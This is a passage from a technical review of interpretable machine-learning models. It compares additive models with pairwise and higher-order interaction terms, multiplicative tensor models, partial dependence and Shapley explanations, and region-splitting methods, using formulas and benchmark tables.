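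Thirty features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. In a model with every term up to order 3, each feature would appear in one curve, 29 surfaces and 406 three-feature terms. Even with pairs alone, moving $x_j$ from $a$ to $b$ changes the output by

$$f_j(b) - f_j(a) + \sum_k \bigl[f_{jk}(b, x_k) - f_{jk}(a, x_k)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all of the feature's partners. In $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = -5$, raising $x_3$ by 1 adds 5 in one surface and subtracts 5 in the other. Both surfaces show a strong effect of $x_3$, but the prediction does not change.

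The model's predictions also determine these surfaces less fully than they determine the terms of disjoint groups. One can add any function of $x_3$ to the first surface and subtract it from the second without changing a prediction, whereas only constants can move between disjoint groups. Purification, described earlier, picks one version of the surfaces for a given data distribution. Overlapping groups also make minimum explanations hard to compute.

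### Selecting larger terms

Sparse interaction additive networks extend the same idea to terms of three or more features. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) first train an ordinary neural network and use it to score how strongly each set of features interacts. A set then gets its own term if its score exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

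The search starts with single features and works upward to avoid scoring every set. It scores a larger set only if more than a share $\tau$ of its subsets with one feature fewer have passed. With $\tau = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a pair needs both of its features to pass, and a triple needs at least two of its three pairs to pass. The rule fits the mathematics, since a three-way interaction requires all three pairwise ones, but it never scores a triple whose pairs all narrowly fail.

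The table gives the mean squared error for different limits on the interaction order. NODE-GA²M is a pairwise model built from differentiable decision trees.

| Data set (records) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | NODE-GA²M | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality (6,497) | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.521 | 0.495 |
| Bicycle rentals (17,379) | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.374 |
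| Household energy (19,735) | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 1.064 | 0.945 |
| Californian housing (20,640) | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.222 | 0.283 |
| Song year (515,345) | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.806 | 0.791 |

Pairs bring most of the improvement, and triples add little except on the housing and song data. On the energy data, every interaction makes the predictions worse, probably because the model overfits. The unrestricted network beats all the sparse networks only on the song data and on a physics data set with 11 million records, where its AUC is 0.823, compared with 0.802 for the order-5 model. This fits the earlier calculation that leaving out interactions does more harm as data accumulate.

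The network's error of 0.374 on the bicycle data is suspiciously high. Tsang and colleagues' unrestricted network had a squared error of about 0.05 on data from the same source. The two teams may have split the data differently, but 0.374 is still not a good benchmark for the sparse models.

The type of term can matter as much as the order. On the housing data, the pairwise trees did better than sparse networks of order 5, and extending the trees to triples lowered their error from 0.222 to 0.175. Enouen and Liu suggest that their networks fit curves that are too smooth to capture differences between city blocks.

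In the bicycle data, a surface plot for hour and type of day and a curve for temperature together explain 84% of the variance. Groups of three features are harder to plot. For latitude, longitude and population in the housing data, Enouen and Liu draw separate maps for low and high population in three parts of California. On the rural northern coast, high population goes with higher prices, a pattern that the separate plots for location and population do not show.

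### Rules about which pairs may appear

Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues (2023), in *GRAND-SLAMIN’ Interpretable Additive Modeling with Structural Constraints*, select the terms while training the model. Each curve has a gate $z_j$ and each pair a gate $z_{jk}$, and a gate of 0 removes its term. The user chooses one of three rules for when a surface may appear:

| Rule | The surface is multiplied by | Condition on the curves |
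|---|---|---|
| None | $z_{jk}$ | None |
| Weak hierarchy | $(z_j + z_k - z_jz_k)\,z_{jk}$ | At least one of the two is in the model |
| Strong hierarchy | $z_jz_kz_{jk}$ | Both are in the model |

The training loss includes the penalty $\lambda\bigl(\sum_j z_j + \alpha \sum_{j<k} z_{jk}\bigr)$, with $\alpha \ge 1$. During training the gates can take values between 0 and 1, and an additional penalty pushes them toward 0 or 1. Once a gate reaches 0, the program stops computing its term, which made training up to ten times as fast.

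Hierarchy limits the number of features a user has to measure, but it does not make the groups disjoint. It can also add useless terms. In the running example with zero means, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have no main effects, so the surface alone would have a penalty of $\alpha\lambda$. Strong hierarchy raises this to $(2+\alpha)\lambda$ because the model must also keep two flat curves.

GRAND-SLAMIN had a higher median AUC than the EBM on 10 of 14 classification data sets. On six of the 14, its reported score comes from a version with a hierarchy rule, so choosing among versions may have improved its results. With weak hierarchy, it beat GAMI-Net, a neural model with the same rule, on seven of eight data sets. With strong hierarchy, it beat Enouen and Liu's networks on six of eight. Many of the differences were below one percentage point.

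The weak and strong versions can use far fewer features than the EBM. On an artificial data set with 500 features, the weak version used 19 and reached an AUC of 89.3%, while the EBM used all 500 and reached 88.0%. On bankruptcy data with 95 features, the strong version typically used seven, but its AUC was 90.5%, compared with 93.9% for the EBM. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the single-feature curves for bicycle rentals varied least between training runs under strong hierarchy.

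### Products of curves

Liu and Hiabu's own model, Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), which they presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, combines features by multiplication:

$$\hat m(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{R}\left(\lambda_+^{(\ell)}\prod_{j=1}^{p} m_{+,j}^{(\ell)}(x_j) \;-\; \lambda_-^{(\ell)}\prod_{j=1}^{p} m_{-,j}^{(\ell)}(x_j)\right).$$

Each of the $R$ stages is a weighted difference of two products, and each product contains one curve for every feature. All the curves are positive, so a higher value on any curve always makes its product larger. If curves could be negative, a higher value might make the product smaller, depending on the signs of the other curves.

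The algorithm fits each stage to the error left by the earlier ones. It starts with flat curves and repeatedly splits one feature's range where a split reduces the error most. It does this on several random resamples, averages similar versions, and then refits the weights of all the stages.

A change of notation makes a stage easier to read. Writing each pair of curves as $m_{\pm,j} = b_j e^{\pm d_j}$ turns the stage into

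$$2\,b(x)\,\sinh\bigl(d(x)\bigr),$$

where $b$ is a constant times the product of the "backbones" $b_j$, and $d$ is a constant plus the sum of the "tilts" $d_j$. The backbones control how strongly the stage acts, and the tilts control its sign.

For small $d$, $\sinh(d)$ is close to $d$, so a stage with flat backbones and small tilts is nearly additive. One stage can also reproduce $x_3(x_1+x_2)$ almost exactly when $x_3$ is positive. With $x_3$ as a backbone and $0.1x_1$ and $0.1x_2$ as tilts, the stage gives $10\,x_3\sinh(0.1(x_1+x_2))$. When $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, the result is $2.013x_3$ instead of $2x_3$. Three curves replace a group of three features, and a hub with 29 partners would need 30 curves.

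A single product of one curve per feature is much more limited. *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models* (Wang, 2025) gives the example $1 + x_1 + (1+k)x_2 + x_1x_2$. A product that matches the constant, the $x_1$ term and the interaction must give $x_2$ a coefficient of 1, so it misses $kx_2$. Wang therefore adds a separate curve for each feature to the product. To show a feature's combined effect, he draws ten curves, each for a different value of the factor contributed by the other features.

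### Why the plots recover the curves

A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one feature changes and the others vary as they do in the data. It can hide interactions, but for a single product $h(x) = \prod_j h_j(x_j)$ it recovers each factor. With $x_j$ held fixed, $h_j(x_j)$ is a constant that one can move outside the average:

$$\text{PD}_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[h_j(x_j)\prod_{k \ne j} h_k(X_k)\Bigr] = h_j(x_j)\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_{k \ne j} h_k(X_k)\Bigr].$$

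The last average does not depend on $x_j$, so the plot has the same shape as $h_j$. The features need not be independent, but the average must be nonzero, which positive curves guarantee. The plot for $x_2$ in the product $x_2x_3$ would be flat if $x_3$ averaged zero.

Multiplying one product's plots for all the features recovers that product up to a constant factor. Liu and Hiabu can therefore rebuild the whole model from the plots of each product and one constant per product. Terms can still cancel in the partial dependence of the whole model, because it is a sum of differences.

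### Does adding effects hide them?

Liu and Hiabu argue that additive explanations lose information when interactions are strong. A Shapley value adds a feature's main effect to its share of the interactions, and these can cancel. For example, in the model $x_1 - 2x_1x_2$ with independent zero-mean features, the main effect of $x_1$ at $(1,1)$ is 1 and its half of the interaction is −1, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 raises the output from −1 to 0.

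One example for partial dependence is the function $x_1^2x_2(1+x_3)$, where $x_3$ averages −1. The factor $1+x_3$ averages zero, so the plot for $x_1$ is flat however strongly $x_1$ affects individual predictions. The partial dependence plot of the whole TSL model was also flat, but the $x_1$ backbone from TSL's first stage showed the quadratic shape.

A group-additive model avoids the cancellation because it keeps interacting features in one term, so it doesn't need to divide an interaction among features or average over it. A term for $\{x_1,x_2,x_3\}$ contains the whole function. With $x_2 = -1$, its slice is $-x_1^2$ at $x_3 = 0$ and $x_1^2$ at $x_3 = -2$, so a reader can see both the shape and the change of sign. For $x_1 - 2x_1x_2$, the pair receives a joint value of −1, which is correct. This approach works only while the group is small enough to slice, and the reason to consider products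 is to handle large groups.

Products, like additive explanations, can show false patterns where data are scarce. In TSL's model of Californian housing, the first stage has peaks at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. The first stage multiplies these peaks, so it predicts high prices in an inland desert that lies at both a peak longitude and a peak latitude. A second stage has to subtract the excess, so someone who reads only the first stage would be misled.

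### Accuracy and the number of stages

Liu and Hiabu compared readable models on 27 regression data sets. TSL was the best of them on five, the EBM on five, and a product model from 2009 on 13. The table gives the RMSE on four of the data sets, using the better of two settings for the 2009 model.

| Data set | EBM | TSL, up to 2 stages | TSL, up to 10 stages | Older product model | Unrestricted boosted trees |
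|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mobility | 20.2 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 17.7 |
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 1,136 | 624 | 682 | 369 |
| Californian housing | 48,866 | 54,558 | 49,376 | 62,162 | 44,971 |
| Red wine quality | 0.599 | 0.621 | 0.644 | 0.611 | 0.559 |

Products clearly suit some data. In the social mobility data, researchers already knew that the effects add on a logarithmic scale, so an additive model of the logarithm might have done just as well. Each result comes from one split of the data and has no confidence interval, so the small differences mean little. Liu and Hiabu acknowledge that the EBM remains the stronger choice when the effects are mostly additive.

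With eight features, a ten-stage model can contain 160 curves, which is arguably too many to be readable. A two-stage model can contain only 32, but limiting TSL to two stages raised the error on the housing data by about 10%. The theoretical guarantee also suggests that accuracy can require many products. For a class of smooth functions, the bound on the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$ for $r$ products, so halving the bound takes four times as many products.

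The curves may not be unique. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same sign in the data. Then doubling the curve for $x_1$ and halving the curve for $x_2$, both only for negative values, leaves every prediction for the observed data unchanged. Liu and Hiabu found that fits to different resamples produced different versions of the same stage, which they call the method's main limitation.

### Regions where interactions are weak

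Suppose $f = x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and $f = -x_1$ otherwise, with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The average effect of $x_1$ is zero. But if we split the data at $x_3 = 0$, each half has a simple additive model.

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, find such splits with a method called GADGET. For each record, they vary $x_1$, hold the other features fixed, and plot the prediction as a curve. They shift each curve so that its average is zero. Without interactions, the shifted curves would coincide, so their squared distances from the average curve measure the interaction. Here half the curves slope up and half slope down.

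GADGET grows a decision tree to reduce these distances. At each step it tries every candidate feature and cutoff, adds up the distances for all features of interest across the two resulting regions, and keeps the split with the smallest total. In the example, a cut at $x_3 = 0.5$ leaves two thirds of the original total, a cut at 0.2 leaves one third, and a cut at 0 leaves nothing. Herbinger and colleagues tested a similar function, with slopes of 3 and −3 and an added effect of $x_3$, on a neural network trained on 500 records. The tree split once, near $x_3 = 0$, which removed almost all of the interaction.

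They also prove that enough splits remove the interactions completely if the tree may split on every feature involved. This can take many splits when effects change smoothly. For $x_1x_3$ with the same distributions, dividing $x_3$ into $k$ equal intervals leaves $1/k^2$ of the total, so two regions leave 25% and ten leave 1%. A second such interaction between two other features would raise the number of regions needed to reach 1% from ten to 100. The explanation also jumps at each boundary, although the model does not.

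### GRANITE

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for regions in which different explanation methods agree. One of its comparisons is between a feature's pure effect and its full effect, using the value function from the section on explaining trained models. The pure effect is the change in value from fixing the feature first, and the full effect is the change from fixing it last. The two differ only because of interactions. In the example at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 > 0$, the pure effect of $x_1$ is 0 and the full effect is 1. Computed within the region $x_3 > 0$ alone, both are 1.

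GRANITE can also leave pairwise interactions in place and remove only those among three or more features. One test function was $x_1 + 0.7x_1x_2$ for $x_3 \ge 0$ and $-x_1 + 0.7x_1x_4$ otherwise. Over the whole data set, all four features belong to one group. A single split at $x_3 = 0$ leaves the group $\{x_1,x_2\}$ on one side and $\{x_1,x_4\}$ on the other, so each region needs only one surface. Users can also specify groups of features, and the splits then only have to remove interactions between the groups.

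For models of bicycle rentals, Herbinger and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement between pure and full effects remained on test data. One split left 26% to 30% of it, depending on the type of model. Trees two levels deep left 10% to 12%, and trees three levels deep left 3% or 4%. A three-level tree can have eight regions, and so 80 curves for ten features. When the method could keep pairwise terms, it split only on the type of day and kept one main surface, for hour and temperature. These percentages measure agreement between explanations, so they do not show how accurately the regional curves would predict rentals.

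The same approach can find regions where correlated features are almost independent, which brings marginal and conditional explanations closer together. It needs a lot of computation because it evaluates the model on every combination of two records for each feature. A sample of 1,000 records requires a million predictions per feature.

### What a reader has to inspect

The table compares the approaches on four functions of a hub $h$ and ten other features. Each feature is positive and has ten levels. Each entry is a number of plots, cells or regions that is enough to show the function exactly or almost exactly.

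| Function | Disjoint groups | Overlapping pairs | Products | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + \dots + x_9x_{10}$ | 5 heatmaps | 5 heatmaps | 10 curves | 100,000 regions |
| $h\,(x_1 + \dots + x_{10})$ | 100 billion cells | 10 heatmaps | 11 curves | 10 regions |
| $x_1 + \dots + x_{10}$, with its sign reversed when $h$ is low | 100 billion cells | 10 heatmaps | 22 curves | 2 regions |
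| $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ | 10 billion cells | Impossible | 10 curves | 1 billion regions |

Disjoint groups are compact when interactions stay within small sets of features. Overlapping pairs also handle hubs, but cannot represent interactions of three or more features. Regions work best when one or two features switch the effects of many others. Products look best in this table partly because the functions in it are simple sums and products. If $f$ is $x_1$ or $-x_1$ depending on $x_3$, and $x_1$ can be negative, a single stage cannot get the signs right, because the stage's sign depends on the sum of a tilt for $x_1$ and a tilt for $x_3$.

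The work of reading a model also depends on more than the number of plots. To find how one feature affects one person's prediction with disjoint groups, a reader needs a single slice of the group's term. With overlapping pairs, the reader adds up the changes from every surface that contains the feature. With products, the reader multiplies each of the feature's curves by the values of the other curves in its product, does this for both values of the feature, and adds the differences across stages. Regions make this task easiest because the reader needs only one curve from the person's region, but comparing two people in different regions requires two sets of curves.
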